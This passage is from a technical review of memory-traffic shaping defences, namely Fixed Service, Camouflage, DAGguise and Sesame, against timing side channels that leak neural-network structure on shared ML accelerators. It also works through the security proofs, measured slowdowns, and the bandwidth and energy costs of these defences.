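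The main weakness of Fixed Service is that tenants can't use each other's spare slots. If one of eight tenants is busy and the rest are idle, the busy one still gets only an eighth of the slots. In the fastest version, an average of 36% of requests were fake, ranging from 2.3% to 87% depending on the program. Neural networks alternate between compute-bound and memory-bound layers, so a fixed share would probably be too large for some layers and too small for others.

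### Matching a distribution

*Camouflage* (2017) describes a less rigid shaper. It delays real requests and adds fake ones so that the gaps between requests match a preset distribution. The memory controller can then schedule the shaped requests freely among everyone else's. *Camouflage* reports speeds up to 50% higher than earlier designs and presents the scheme as a tunable trade-off between security and performance.

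Deutsch and colleagues show with a small example that traffic can match the target distribution and still be distinguishable. Suppose the distribution has one gap of 200 cycles and one of 400. The shaper can send requests at cycles 0, 200 and 600, or at cycles 0, 400 and 600. Both sequences match the distribution, but which one the shaper produces can depend on when the victim's real requests arrive. An attacker that repeatedly times its own reads will notice a delay near cycle 200 in one case and near cycle 400 in the other, and so learns something about the victim.

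The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of gaps. Ten gaps of each length can be arranged in 184,756 orders, so the order could carry up to about 17 bits of information. How much of that information would be about the secret depends on the victim.

Fixing the order in advance, or choosing it at random independently of the victim's requests, would remove this leak. Camouflage's distribution also does not account for banks, so a victim that favours one bank would slow an attacker using the same bank. According to Deutsch and colleagues, Camouflage was meant to hide only coarse timing from an attacker without a precise clock.

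Several of the attacks on neural networks use coarse timing. The attack by Banerjee and colleagues used the volume of traffic in intervals of 400 cycles, and a layer lasts far longer than that. Camouflage might therefore hide much of what such an attacker needs, but this is only a guess. The definition of indistinguishability is meant to remove the need to guess which details a future attacker will find useful.

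Camouflage is also awkward to set up. Neighbouring programs that use a lot of memory slow the victim down, which lengthens the gaps between its requests. To choose a distribution that performs well, an operator therefore has to measure the victim alongside the programs it will share the machine with. In a public cloud, those programs belong to other customers, who may want to keep their own memory use secret.

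### DAGguise

DAGguise aims for the security of Fixed Service while letting tenants share bandwidth as they need it. Its target pattern is a graph. Each node is a memory request, labelled with a bank and as a read or a write. An arrow from one request to another means that the later one can't start until the earlier one has finished, and a number on the arrow gives the delay between them. If an arrow with weight *w* leads from request 1 to request 2, then

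arrival time of request 2 = completion time of request 1 + *w*.

Deutsch and colleagues represent memory requests as a directed acyclic request graph, or rDAG, in which the arrows between requests never lead back to an earlier one. Requests with no path between them can be in the memory controller at the same time.

DAGguise's graph does not fix how long a request spends in the memory controller, so a request that takes longer than usual delays all the requests that depend on it. This is the main difference from Fixed Service, where every request has a fixed time slot.

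#### Slowing down without leaking

In the earlier example, the pattern had a request 150 cycles after each answer. Suppose an unprotected neighbour makes a request every 300 cycles. There is little competition for memory, so answers still take 100 cycles and the shaper sends a request every 250 cycles. If the neighbour speeds up to one request every 25 cycles, the shaper's requests have to queue, and each takes 175 cycles. The shaper still waits 150 cycles after each answer, so it sends a request every 325 cycles. This frees nearly a quarter of its bandwidth for the busy neighbour, without the shaper measuring the competition or changing the graph.

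An attacker can slow the shaper down, but the change in rate shows it only the effect of its own requests. The time of the shaper's next request depends on the graph and on when the last answer arrived. That arrival time depends on the attacker's traffic and the shaper's earlier requests, and none of these depends on whether the earlier requests were real or fake. If several protected tenants share the memory, they also slow each other down, but each responds only to the others' shaped traffic.

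#### Choosing the graph

Storing an arbitrary graph would take a lot of hardware, so DAGguise builds its graphs by repeating a simple template. Each template has one, two, four or eight parallel sequences of requests, with the same delay between consecutive requests and a chosen proportion of writes. In a template with four sequences, each sequence alternates between two banks, and in one with two sequences, each cycles through four banks. Shortening the delay or adding sequences makes the graph denser, which gives the protected program more bandwidth and leaves less for its neighbours.

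The operator runs the program alone with different graphs and picks one that gives good speed for the bandwidth it uses. One of the test programs, DocDist, compares a private document with a public one. Its speed rose quickly as its bandwidth increased to 3 GB/s and hardly improved beyond 4 GB/s. Deutsch and colleagues chose four sequences with delays of 100 memory cycles, and made only one in every thousand requests a write because DocDist rarely writes to memory. Unlike Camouflage, this procedure needs no information about the neighbours.

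The choice of graph does not affect security, provided it does not depend on the secret. In DocDist, the program is public and only the document is secret, so the operator can safely tune the graph to the program.

On a machine-learning accelerator, the model itself may be the secret. Deutsch and colleagues assume that an attacker can reconstruct the whole graph, so a graph tuned to each model could reveal which model was running. One graph for all models would avoid this but would fit many of them badly. A provider could instead use a few graphs, each shared by many models, so that the attacker learned only which group a model belonged to. The same problem arises when a shaper changes its rate during a run to suit different layers.

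#### Hardware and speed

DAGguise needs little extra hardware. Each protected tenant needs a private queue, registers for the graph's parameters, and logic to track the next request. With a simple template, the logic only has to store whether each bank is waiting for an answer, whether its next request is a read or a write, and how many cycles remain. Hardware for eight tenants would take up 0.037 square millimetres in an older 45-nanometre manufacturing process. Trusted software has to load the registers and save them when the processor switches between programs.

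Deutsch and colleagues simulated two machines. Speeds are averages over all the programs, relative to running the same programs together on unprotected memory.

- On two cores, they ran DocDist beside one of fifteen standard benchmark programs. DAGguise slowed the machine by 10% and was 6% faster than Fixed Service.
- On eight cores, they ran two copies of DocDist and two of a program that matches DNA sequences, beside four copies of an unprotected benchmark. DAGguise slowed the machine by 34% and was 12% faster than Fixed Service.

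The average speedup over Fixed Service was not shared evenly between programs. On two cores, the unprotected benchmark ran 20% faster under DAGguise than under Fixed Service, but DocDist, the protected program, ran 7% slower. When the benchmark hardly used memory, DAGguise was sometimes slower overall, because the benchmark had no use for the bandwidth that the shaper gave up. On eight cores, most programs ran faster under DAGguise than under Fixed Service, including most of the protected ones.

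Deutsch and colleagues compared DAGguise with the version of Fixed Service that rotates bank groups. This is the fair choice for tenants that share all the banks, since DAGguise also lets them do so. But that version is much slower than the one with separate ranks, which they did not compare with DAGguise. They also left out Camouflage because it does not fully hide which banks the victim uses. They attribute most of the slowdown in both DAGguise and Fixed Service to hiding the banks.

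None of these programs is a neural network, so the 10% and 34% figures are a poor guide to the overhead of shaping on an accelerator. The tiles an accelerator will need are determined well in advance, so it might keep its private queue full and waste fewer slots than a processor does. It also tends to use far more bandwidth, which leaves less for fake requests.

### What the proof covers

Deutsch and colleagues used Rosette, a programming system that can search automatically for counterexamples, to prove indistinguishability for a model of DAGguise. The search can examine all possible request traces, but only over a fixed number of cycles. To extend the result to runs of any length, they used a method called *k*-induction, which has two steps:

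1. Start the model from a reset and look for two victim traces and an attacker trace that give the attacker different answers within *k* cycles. There must be none.
2. Start two copies of the model in any states at all. Give them the same attacker requests and any victim requests, and assume that the attacker's answers match for *k* cycles. Look for a case in which they differ in the next cycle. Again there must be none.

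Together, the steps show that the answers always match, because they match for the first *k* cycles, and whenever they have matched for *k* cycles, they also match in the next one.

The proof succeeded with *k* = 6. With *k* = 5, the search produces a counterexample, but this is because the two copies can start in states that would never occur together in practice, such as with a request already in progress in only one of them. It does not reveal a flaw in DAGguise. The difference between the copies may take a few cycles to reach the attacker, so *k* must be large enough for a request to pass through the whole system.

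The proof is sound, but the modelled machine is much simpler than the one in the speed tests. Its memory always responds in 2 cycles, and its controller serves requests in the order they arrive. Real controllers often reorder requests to save time, and a real DRAM access takes tens of cycles and depends on the memory's recent activity. The modelled graph is a single chain of requests, while DocDist's has four parallel sequences. Deutsch and colleagues say they could extend the proof to more complex controllers and graphs. That could take much more computation, because a slower memory needs a larger *k* and the search time rises steeply with *k*.

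The informal security argument carries over to a realistic controller, as long as the controller treats real and fake requests alike and the graph fixes everything that affects timing. We can't use the model to check the second condition, because it includes only the effects its designers thought of.

#### Pauses for RowHammer

The model leaves out, for example, the pauses some DRAM makes to guard against RowHammer, in which heavy use of one row corrupts neighbouring rows. Some newer memory counts how often each row is opened and pauses when a count gets too high. DAGguise fixes the bank of each request but not the row. Two victims with identical shaped traffic could therefore cause different numbers of pauses if one repeatedly opened the same row and the other spread its requests over many rows. An attacker would notice the pauses because they would delay its own requests. Bostancı and colleagues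 note that neither DAGguise nor Camouflage closes this channel, though they think both could be adapted.

*When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) applies the principle of shaping to the pauses. Its design, TPRAC, performs the protective work at regular intervals whether or not any row needs it, so the timing no longer depends on what the tenants do. The memory controller needs only one extra 24-bit register to hold the interval. *Loaded Dice* (2026) presents a different RowHammer defence and suggests combining it with similar fixed, activity-independent pauses. Protecting a tenant on such memory would take both a shaper for the requests and a fixed schedule for the pauses.

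#### When the program stops

DAGguise does not hide how long a program runs, and neither do Fixed Service, temporal partitioning or Camouflage. Deutsch and colleagues regard this as a problem to fix in the program, since the memory hardware can't determine when a program should finish.

In the one-bit example, if the victim needs five real requests, it sends the last at cycle 1,000 when the bit is 0 and at cycle 2,000 when the bit is 1. If the shaper stops as soon as the victim finishes, an attacker can read the bit from the length of the run, even though the traffic was identical until the shaper stopped.

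This exclusion is important for machine learning. Banerjee and colleagues identified most layers from their running time alone, and Song and colleagues estimated the length of a model's answer from how long the memory stayed busy. A shaper can hide the boundaries between layers by keeping to one pattern for the whole run. To hide the run's total length as well, it has to keep sending fake requests until a time that does not depend on the secret, such as when the longest permitted answer would finish.

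## How is a shaper built into an ML accelerator, and does it stop the attack?

Shaping memory traffic is easier in an ML accelerator than for ordinary programs, where a shaper such as DAGguise must handle whatever request the program makes next. The compiler can work out most of a neural network's requests before the network runs, because it has already chosen how to cut each layer into tiles and in what order to load them, and those choices rarely depend on the input. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the compiler can therefore pick a traffic pattern in advance and tune the tiles to suit it, whereas shapers such as Camouflage need extra logic to adapt while a program runs.

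Accelerators also have fewer fine-grained timing differences to hide. They generally run without conditional branches, and a dedicated circuit can finish a step such as clipping negative values to zero in a fixed number of cycles. The timing that does leak is therefore coarse, such as the total number of cycles a layer takes (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*). However, some accelerators skip zeros to save time, so their speed depends on the data, and some networks fetch different parts of memory for different inputs.

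### Sesame

Sesame, the modified VTA that Banerjee and colleagues built in 2020, splits shaping between the compiler and the hardware. The customer marks which data are secret and says whether other tenants will share the chip. If the model is secret, the compiler replaces ordinary loads and stores with versions that go through the shaper. If only the user's input is secret, it encrypts the data and leaves the traffic unshaped. That fits the view that bandwidth doesn't reveal inputs, but with a language model the unshaped traffic would expose the length of the answer.

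The compiler then removes irregularities that the hardware would otherwise have to handle at run time. It splits inputs and weights into bursts of a single size, much smaller than a tile, and pads the edges to fill the last burst. It arranges the data so that no burst crosses from one DRAM row into the next, because crossing would make that burst slower than the others. Some tilings also make successive loads compete for the same bank. The accelerator's transfer engine reports these conflicts while the compiler is trying out tilings, and the compiler moves the affected data to a different bank.

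After that, the hardware can be simple:

1. The transfer engine puts each tenant's real bursts in a queue. When the queue is full, the accelerator stops issuing loads.
2. A timer sets the shaping rate. Each time it expires, the shaper sends one burst.
3. If no real burst is waiting, a generator supplies a fake one of the same size. It uses only addresses in the tenant's own memory, because a request anywhere else would violate the access rules.

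Trusted software sets the rate and the address range for each tenant. A second copy of the shaper handles writes, which hides when a layer finishes writing its output. Fake writes must not damage real data. In 2021, Banerjee and colleagues suggested attaching an encrypted flag to each write so that the memory, but not an observer, can distinguish real writes from fake ones.

In the earlier example, each of the layer's tiles holds 512 KB and needs 4 milliseconds of arithmetic. If bursts are 256 bytes long, the timer expires every 0.64 microseconds at 400 MB/s, the rate in Sesame's speed tests. The real data for one tile fill 2,048 slots, which takes about 1.3 milliseconds. Fake bursts fill the next 4,200 or so, until the arithmetic unit is ready for another tile. An observer sees 6,250 identical bursts every 4 milliseconds and can't tell where one tile ends and the next begins.

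#### A possible gap

Sesame fixes the time and size of each burst but not its bank. Real bursts go to the bank that holds the data and fake ones go to free banks, so the sequence of banks can still depend on the model. DAGguise includes the bank in its target pattern because a co-tenant can detect which bank is being used.

Banerjee and colleagues leave attacks on addresses out of the prototype because they assume that such attacks need physical access to the machine, but the attack considered here needs only a clock. They also describe Sesame as safe against a co-tenant that observes its traffic at any level of detail. This is plausible for traffic volume, but they did not test whether Sesame hides which memory banks are accessed. Adding a fixed order of banks to the traffic pattern would probably fix this, and an accelerator could do so better than a processor because its compiler decides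 where the data go.

Sesame relies on partitioning to handle competition inside the chip, but the designer has some choice about where to use partitioning and where to use shaping. The designer can shape everything that leaves a small protected area, so that the queues beyond it don't need partitioning, or protect a larger area by partitioning inside the chip and shaping only the traffic to memory.

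### After Sesame

Sesame's successor, *Triton* (2023), lets the customer choose protections in finer detail. The customer declares individual secrets within a model or an input and states what the attacker can observe, and the compiler writes the resulting policy into each instruction. The reported overhead ranges from 6% to 64% across deployments. Much of the difference presumably comes from switching off protections a customer doesn't need, so the 6% doesn't measure the overhead of shaping.

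Few designers of secure accelerators seem to have used traffic shaping. *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 51 designs, published between 2018 and 2025, for trusted execution environments, which protect a program from the rest of the machine it runs on. It sorts the main protections into access control, memory encryption and attestation (proof that the hardware and software are genuine). Traffic shaping is not among them, and the survey includes neither Sesame nor *Triton*.

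More recent work has further reduced the overhead of encryption and integrity checks. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) describes an accelerator that moves almost no more data than an unprotected one, whereas a scheme based on Intel's SGX moves about 30% more. More efficient integrity checks do not hide the pattern of bursts, so Sesame, now six years old, remains the main source of evidence on whether shaping protects an accelerator.

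### The security test

Banerjee and colleagues tested the shaper on the six image classifiers from their attack. They ran each fifty times, and the median traffic was the same at every sample. They then gave the shaped traces to an attacker who looks for layer boundaries.

Since the writes never stop, this attacker can't look for the end of a layer's output. Instead, it measures in advance how long every possible layer takes and combines those times to list the moments when a boundary could occur. It then compares the bandwidth before and after each one. A threshold sets the smallest change that counts as a boundary.

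Banerjee and colleagues increased the attacker's sensitivity until it found every boundary, then counted its false alarms. The test therefore fixes recall at 1.00, which explains the odd value in the results for unshaped traffic. Precision here is the share of the attacker's claimed boundaries that are correct at that sensitivity. Dividing the number of real boundaries by the precision gives the number of claims the attacker made.

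| Network | Layer boundaries | Precision without shaping | Precision with shaping | Claims needed with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4 | 1.00 | 0.03 | about 130 |
| VGG-11 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.01 | about 600 |
| VGG-16 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.00011 | about 100,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 23 | 0.64 | below 0.0001 | attack failed |
| ResNet-34 | 36 | 0.72 | below 0.0001 | attack failed |
| ResNet-50 | 52 | 0.33 | below 0.0001 | attack failed |

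On the ResNets, the attacker still missed boundaries after making more than 10,000 false claims for each real boundary, which Banerjee and colleagues counted as a failure. The attack on VGG-16 narrowly avoided being counted as a failure, at about 9,000 claims per boundary.

The scores depend heavily on requiring the attacker to find every boundary. Three of VGG-16's boundaries lie between layers whose traffic looks alike even without a shaper. The attacker needed only about 3,000 claims to find the other eight. A real attacker might settle for half the boundaries if most of its claims were right, but Banerjee and colleagues don't report precision at lower recall.

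The precision figures are also hard to judge because there is no score for blind guessing to compare them with. An attacker who called every counter reading a boundary would find every boundary, and at 250,000 readings a second would make 100,000 claims in 0.4 seconds. If VGG-16 took about that long to run, the detector did no better than guessing, which is the result a good shaper should produce. For AlexNet, the detector made 130 claims, far fewer than blind guessing would need for a run of any realistic length. The attacker's list of possible layer times may account for the whole difference, or the shaped trace may still have leaked some information. Comparing the detector with one that had only the list would show whether the trace helped.

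For AlexNet, 130 candidate boundaries may not be enough to protect the model. There are about 11 million ways to choose four boundaries from 130, which a computer can check quickly. An attacker could rule out any choice that implies an impossible running time for a layer or layer sizes that don't fit together. The attacks described earlier used similar constraints to reduce a huge number of structures to a couple of dozen. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that so many false alarms make it infeasible to reconstruct the layers. Their conclusion is convincing for VGG-16 and the ResNets but less so for AlexNet.

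#### How far to trust it

The best evidence for the shaper is the flat trace. A timer that sends identical bursts at equal intervals should hide tile sizes and layer boundaries from anyone counting bytes, and the medians suggest that the hardware worked as intended. However, a median over fifty runs would not show a deviation that occurred in only a few of them, and an attacker who records many runs could search for such deviations. Banerjee and colleagues also offer no formal proof like the one for DAGguise.

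Shaping was less effective against the second stage of the attack, which identifies the layers. When given the true layer boundaries, the classifiers did about as well on shaped traffic as an attacker who knows only how long each layer takes. An attacker who learned the boundaries another way, for example from the chip's power consumption, could therefore still identify most layers.

It isn't clear whether Banerjee and colleagues retrained any classifier on shaped traces. Their boundary detector does adapt to some extent, by using layer times instead of writes. But an adaptive attacker could also rent the same hardware, run known models through the shaper, and train on the results. The attacker would gain nothing from this if the trace were perfectly flat. Retraining would help test whether it is, because a classifier may pick up small differences that nobody thought to measure.

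Song and colleagues ran this kind of test on a defence against their own GPU attack. Under the defence, the victim always keeps 256 MiB of memory in use. They let the attacker relearn its decision rule from traces collected under the defence, then scored it on traces it had not seen.

The test has other limits. Like the attack on unshaped traffic, it didn't include a co-tenant timing its own requests, and all the results come from one small FPGA board running image classifiers. The 2021 paper also gives the same precision figures but describes a different detector, which uses only reads and groups similar stretches of traffic, so it is uncertain which attack produced them. The test shows that shaping defeats one reasonable attack on one device, but it doesn't give a good estimate of what a determined attacker could recover.

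### What an observer can still learn

#### Running time

Like DAGguise, Sesame's shaper does not hide how long a program runs. When the shaper sends traffic at a fixed rate, the running time can reveal the model's size. For example, if memory traffic limits the whole run and the rate is 400 MB a second, a 50-millisecond run means that the model loads about 20 MB. An attacker can get a precise running time by repeating the measurement over many pictures.

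Sesame relies on the scheduler to limit this leak by giving each job whole time slices. With slices of 50 milliseconds, a model that needs 62 milliseconds and one that needs 95 both take two slices, or 100 milliseconds. The observer learns only how many slices the job used. Longer slices hide more but leave the accelerator idle for more time. A single slice long enough for the largest model would hide the differences completely, provided the shaper keeps running until the slice ends.

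In Sesame, the model's owner chooses the length of the time slice. An unusual length could help identify the model, so it would be safer for the provider to offer a few standard lengths. Banerjee and colleagues treat time slices as part of the platform that Sesame runs on and don't test them.

Slices also don't hide how often people use a model. Sesame shapes traffic only while it is processing secret data, so an observer can see when each run begins. Hiding that would require sending fake traffic between runs.

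#### The shaping rate

Anyone who can measure the traffic can determine its rate. This is harmless if every tenant with the same share of the chip gets the same rate. But Sesame lets each program set its own rate, and a rate tuned to a particular model reveals something about that model.

#### Addresses

An observer who can read addresses may be able to undo the shaping. Real bursts mostly read a layer's weights in order, but fake bursts need not, which could help the observer tell them apart. Even if they looked alike, a read from an address the accelerator had recently written to would still suggest that a new layer had started. Banerjee and colleagues point to two existing remedies. One is to encrypt the addresses sent to memory, which requires memory that can decrypt them. The other is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which keeps changing where the data are stored.

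Encrypting addresses on the bus doesn't protect against every observer. On an ordinary processor, the operating system controls the page tables and can make each access to a chosen page cause a fault. These faults reveal which pages a protected program uses. The operating system can do this in software, without monitoring the bus.

### Why addresses need a separate defence

A shaper controls the timing and size of requests but not their addresses, and an address can reveal which data the program wanted. The clearest example is an embedding table, which turns a word or a user's attribute into a list of numbers that a network can process. Each word or attribute has its own row, so the address of a lookup identifies it. The compiler can determine that a lookup will happen but not which row it will read, because that depends on the user's input. If a shaper delays the lookup to a fixed time slot,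 the request still goes to the same row.

*Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe et al., 2025) demonstrated the leak on a processor with SGX, which isolates a program from the operating system. The victim looked up one row of a 256-row table. A program on another core filled parts of the shared cache with its own data, then timed its reads to find which part the victim had disturbed. The slowest reads pointed to the correct row. The attacker averaged ten measurements and used the table's physical address, which a malicious operating system could learn.

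The simplest defence is to read the whole table for every lookup, which is fast enough for small tables but too slow for tables with millions of rows. ORAM scales better. In one version, Path ORAM, the program stores the rows in a tree and assigns each row to a random leaf. To fetch a row, it reads everything on the path to that leaf, gives the row a new random leaf, and writes the path back. Two lookups of the same word therefore follow unrelated paths. An observer can still count the lookups and see when they happen, so ORAM doesn't replace a shaper.

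It can also be slow. Umar and colleagues ran a GPT-2 language model with 355 million parameters on a server processor. Reading a 256-token prompt took 184 milliseconds without protection, 3,356 milliseconds with Path ORAM, and 251 milliseconds with Circuit ORAM, a version better suited to software.

Their preferred method avoids the lookup and took 190 milliseconds. The program runs the token's number through many hash functions and passes the results through a small neural network, which computes the embedding. The network reads the same weights in the same order for every token, so its requests are again predictable when the compiler runs. That should make it a good match for a shaper. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose slightly, from 14.6 to 15.0. The researchers had to retrain the whole model, and the method doesn't hide the length of the prompt.

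Some networks with very wide layers leak in the same way as embedding tables. To save work, they use only the few neurons that matter for each input, so the weights they fetch depend on that input. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) hides the choice of neurons while training such networks on a processor. Its specialised lookups made each batch 13 to 470 times faster than Path ORAM did. It does not address timing attacks, so a customer who also wanted to keep the timing of requests secret would need to add a shaper.

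## How much bandwidth, time and energy does shaping cost?

A shaper like Sesame's sends the same number of bytes every second, so most of its overhead depends on the shaping rate. If the rate is too low, the accelerator waits for data, and if it is too high, the shaper fills the spare slots with fake requests. Both problems can occur in a single run of a neural network, because some layers need far more data per second than others.

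### Waste and delay at a constant rate

Suppose a layer has to move *D* bytes and do *C* seconds of arithmetic, and the shaper sends *B* bytes a second. Double buffering lets loading and arithmetic overlap, so the layer takes as long as the slower of the two:

*T* = max(*C*, *D*/*B*).

This ignores the wait for the first tile, and it assumes that the scratchpad is too small to load much of the next layer early. The shaper keeps sending until the run ends, so

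fake traffic = *B* × total time − total real bytes.

A network might have two layers that each need 10 milliseconds of arithmetic, with the first needing 10 MB of data and the second 40 MB. Keeping the arithmetic unit busy then takes 1 GB/s of memory bandwidth for the first layer and 4 GB/s for the second.

Shaping at 4 GB/s delays neither layer, and the run takes 20 milliseconds. The shaper sends 80 MB, but only 50 MB is real, so 37.5% of the traffic is fake. At 2 GB/s, the first layer still takes 10 milliseconds, but the second takes 20. The run lasts 30 milliseconds, and 10 MB of the 60 MB sent, or 16.7%, is fake.

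| Shaping rate | Running time | Total traffic | Fake traffic | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 50 ms | 50 MB | 0 MB | 0% |
| 2 GB/s | 30 ms | 60 MB | 10 MB | 16.7% |
| 3 GB/s | 23.3 ms | 70 MB | 20 MB | 28.6% |
| 4 GB/s | 20 ms | 80 MB | 30 MB | 37.5% |
| 8 GB/s | 20 ms | 160 MB | 110 MB | 68.8% |

Between 1 and 4 GB/s, each extra gigabyte per second adds 10 MB of fake traffic, all of it during the first layer. The first extra gigabyte per second saves 20 milliseconds, the second saves 6.7 and the third saves 3.3. Raising the rate above 4 GB/s saves no more time.

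The same pattern holds for longer networks. Raising the rate speeds up only the layers that are memory-bound at that rate, and adds fake requests only to the compute-bound ones. Shaping therefore adds little overhead when a network's layers all need data at about the same rate, but when their needs differ, any constant rate wastes bandwidth, time or both.

The total time in the formula is how long the shaper stays on, which may be longer than the run. If the operator hides the running time by giving every job a 50-millisecond slice, a shaper at 4 GB/s sends 200 MB per slice, and for the example network 75% of that is fake. A lower rate then adds no time, as long as the job still finishes within the slice. At 1 GB/s, the example network would take exactly 50 milliseconds and need no fake traffic.

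Hiding how often people use the model takes more bandwidth, because the shaper has to keep running even when the model is idle. If the example network runs ten times a second, it needs 500 MB of real data a second. A shaper running continuously at 4 GB/s would send eight times as much.

### Measured slowdowns

Banerjee and colleagues (2021) fixed the rate at 200 MB/s on their VTA board and let the compiler choose the best tiles for that rate. The image classifiers ran 14.6% slower on average and 19.3% slower at worst.

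These figures cover only the slowdown from shaping, at a single rate. Banerjee and colleagues don't report how much of the traffic was fake. In the two-layer example, shaping at either 4 GB/s or 8 GB/s would cause no slowdown, but shaping at 8 GB/s would send nearly four times as much fake traffic.

The average may also be too low for complete networks. The bandwidth trace for VGG-16 shows 12 layers, and Banerjee and colleagues describe a similar plot in their earlier paper as showing the convolution layers. VGG-16 also has three fully connected layers, which hold about nine tenths of its weights. At one byte per weight, those layers take up about 124 MB, which would take 0.31 seconds to load at 400 MB/s and 0.62 seconds at 200 MB/s. If the speed tests also left these layers out, shaping a whole VGG-16 at 200 MB/s could slow it considerably more than reported.

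#### One tile size for every layer

The compiler could use the same tile size throughout the network instead of shaping the traffic. This needs no fake requests or new hardware, but the tiles fit some layers badly. Banerjee and colleagues timed 800 tile configurations for each network to estimate the slowdown. The median configuration took about 1.2 times as long as the fastest, and some took 1.6 to 2.0 times as long.

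This is only a rough guide to the cost of uniform tiles. The 800 configurations seem to have included different combinations of tile sizes across layers, and an owner who wanted a single size would choose the best one, which could be faster than the median.

Uniform tiles also hide less information than a shaper does. The intervals between tiles still depend on how much arithmetic each one needs, so an observer could tell compute-bound layers from memory-bound ones. The shaper's average overhead was 14.6%, so uniform tiles seem worth using only if the owner can't change the hardware.

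#### Sesame's overhead

Sesame's headline overhead of 3.96% to 34.87% is for several defences combined. The detailed results depend on how tenants share the chip and whether the QARMA or AES cipher encrypts the data. The lower ends of their ranges differ slightly from the headline figure.

| Arrangement | Slowdown with QARMA | Slowdown with AES |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant at a time | 3.77% to 25.81% | 4.92% to 34.87% |
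| Four tenants side by side | 3.31% to 12.78% | 4.86% to 16.73% |

The lowest figures probably come from runs where only the user's input was secret, since Sesame doesn't shape traffic in those runs. When the model is secret, the figures also include the overhead of shaping traffic, at 400 MB/s for a tenant with the whole chip, and of wiping the scratchpad that held the weights. Banerjee and colleagues don't report the shaper's slowdown separately.

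Comparing the two ciphers gives a rough estimate of how much slowdown comes from sources other than encryption. The prototype imitates encryption by adding a delay to every 16-byte access, 10 nanoseconds for QARMA and 20 for AES. With one tenant at a time, the longer delay raised the worst slowdown by about 9 percentage points. The first 10 nanoseconds probably added no more than the second 10, because the accelerator can continue its arithmetic during part of a short delay. That leaves 17 to 26 points of the worst slowdown for the shaper, tile padding and scratchpad wiping together.

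The cost formula would not predict most of this slowdown. A rate of 400 MB/s is the tenant's full share of the memory bandwidth, so the shaper should rarely hold data back for lack of bandwidth. The slowdown more likely comes from wiping, from bursts that wait for the timer, and from padding, which increases *D*. The formula's result is therefore best treated as a minimum. The 14.6% from the 2021 paper is still the better estimate for shaping alone, though it applies to a lower rate.

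With four tenants, each had only a quarter of the chip and ran slowly even without protection, so the lower percentages do not mean that protection took less time. Banerjee and colleagues explain that memory bandwidth was already the main bottleneck for networks with large layers, such as AlexNet and the VGGs.

The shaper itself is small. It increased the accelerator's use of the FPGA's general-purpose logic by about 5% and its use of registers by about a third. Its queues also took 3.2% of the FPGA's larger memory blocks, which were scarce because the unprotected accelerator already used 92% of them.

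### Bandwidth taken from other tenants

The protected program's slowdown is a poor guide to how shaping affects its neighbours. Suppose several accelerators share a memory that delivers 8 GB/s, and one of them runs the two-layer network. Without shaping, the network uses an average of 2.5 GB/s and leaves 5.5 GB/s for the others. When shaped at 4 GB/s, it runs just as fast but leaves only 4 GB/s. When shaped at 2 GB/s, it leaves 6 GB/s, more than it did without shaping, but takes 50% longer to run.

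If every accelerator runs the same protected network, the rate that makes each tenant's runs fastest can give the machine its lowest total throughput. The memory can serve two tenants at 4 GB/s, which together complete 100 runs a second, four at 2 GB/s, which complete 133, or eight at 1 GB/s, which complete 160. Each run takes longer at the lower rates, but total throughput rises because fake requests use less of the memory bandwidth. Lower rates help only when memory bandwidth is scarce and there are enough accelerators to use it. If arithmetic is the scarcer resource, the higher rate makes better use of the hardware.

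Neither paper by Banerjee and colleagues reports how shaping affects an unprotected neighbour. DAGguise's slowdowns of 10% and 34% include the effect on neighbours, so they aren't directly comparable with the 14.6%, which covers only the protected program.

The load on neighbours also depends on whether the provider already partitions memory bandwidth. If each tenant has a fixed quarter of the bandwidth and cannot borrow more, fake requests use energy but take no bandwidth from other tenants, because the slots they fill would have stayed empty. Fake requests add to the neighbours' load when tenants would otherwise share their unused bandwidth.

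Sesame's write shaper also sends fake requests, which add to the load. Suppose the example network writes 5 MB of results during its 20-millisecond run. If the write shaper runs at 1 GB/s, it sends 20 MB in that time, three quarters of it fake. The memory has to handle these writes on top of the 80 MB of reads.

A tenant running several programs at once has a similar choice. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) point out that a program's threads can either share one target pattern or have one each. With a shared pattern, a request from any thread can fill the next suitable slot, so the shaper sends fewer fake requests, but the operator may have to retune the pattern for each possible number of threads.

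### Energy

A fake request that reaches the DRAM uses about as much energy as a real one. If moving a byte takes *e* joules and the rest of the machine draws *P* watts, a run of total time *T* uses

*E* = *T* × (*eB* + *P*).

At 4 GB/s, the memory in the example moves 80 MB to deliver 50 MB, so the energy for data transfers rises by 60%. At 2 GB/s it rises by only 20%, but the rest of the machine must stay on 10 milliseconds longer. The lower rate therefore saves energy only if *P* is less than the power needed to move 2 GB of data a second. The rest of a server probably draws much more than that, so the faster rate would usually use less energy despite its extra fake traffic.

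Work on memory protection supports the assumption that memory energy rises roughly in proportion to traffic. In simulations for *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, a scheme that added 30% to a server accelerator's memory traffic added 30.8% to its memory energy, and one that added 12.5% to the traffic added 13.8% to the energy. The extra requests fetched security data and were not fake, but DRAM does the same work for real and fake requests.

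On ordinary processors, the memory controller can reduce the energy used by fake requests by skipping the DRAM access, as DAGguise does, and by switching a group of idle chips into a low-power state. In simulations of Fixed Service, these two measures and a third, which avoids reopening a row that the next request needs, cut memory energy by 52.5%, to within 3.4% of an unprotected system. Those two figures imply that the fake requests and closed rows had more than doubled memory energy. However, the initial increase reported from the same simulations was no more than 19%, so the size of the original increase is uncertain.

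An accelerator can use these savings only if the attacker is a co-tenant who can measure only timing. A skipped request could show up in measurements of the memory's power, and perhaps in an operator's traffic counter. Sesame is meant to resist an operator who can count traffic, and it sends real transfers for its fake bursts, so every fake burst uses bandwidth and energy.

### Encryption and integrity data

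Shaping competes for bandwidth with integrity checks, which store hashes called message authentication codes (MACs) with the data. An 8-byte MAC for every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to the traffic. Some schemes also store a version number for each block and protect these numbers with a tree of hashes, to stop an attacker from replacing a block and its MAC with older copies.

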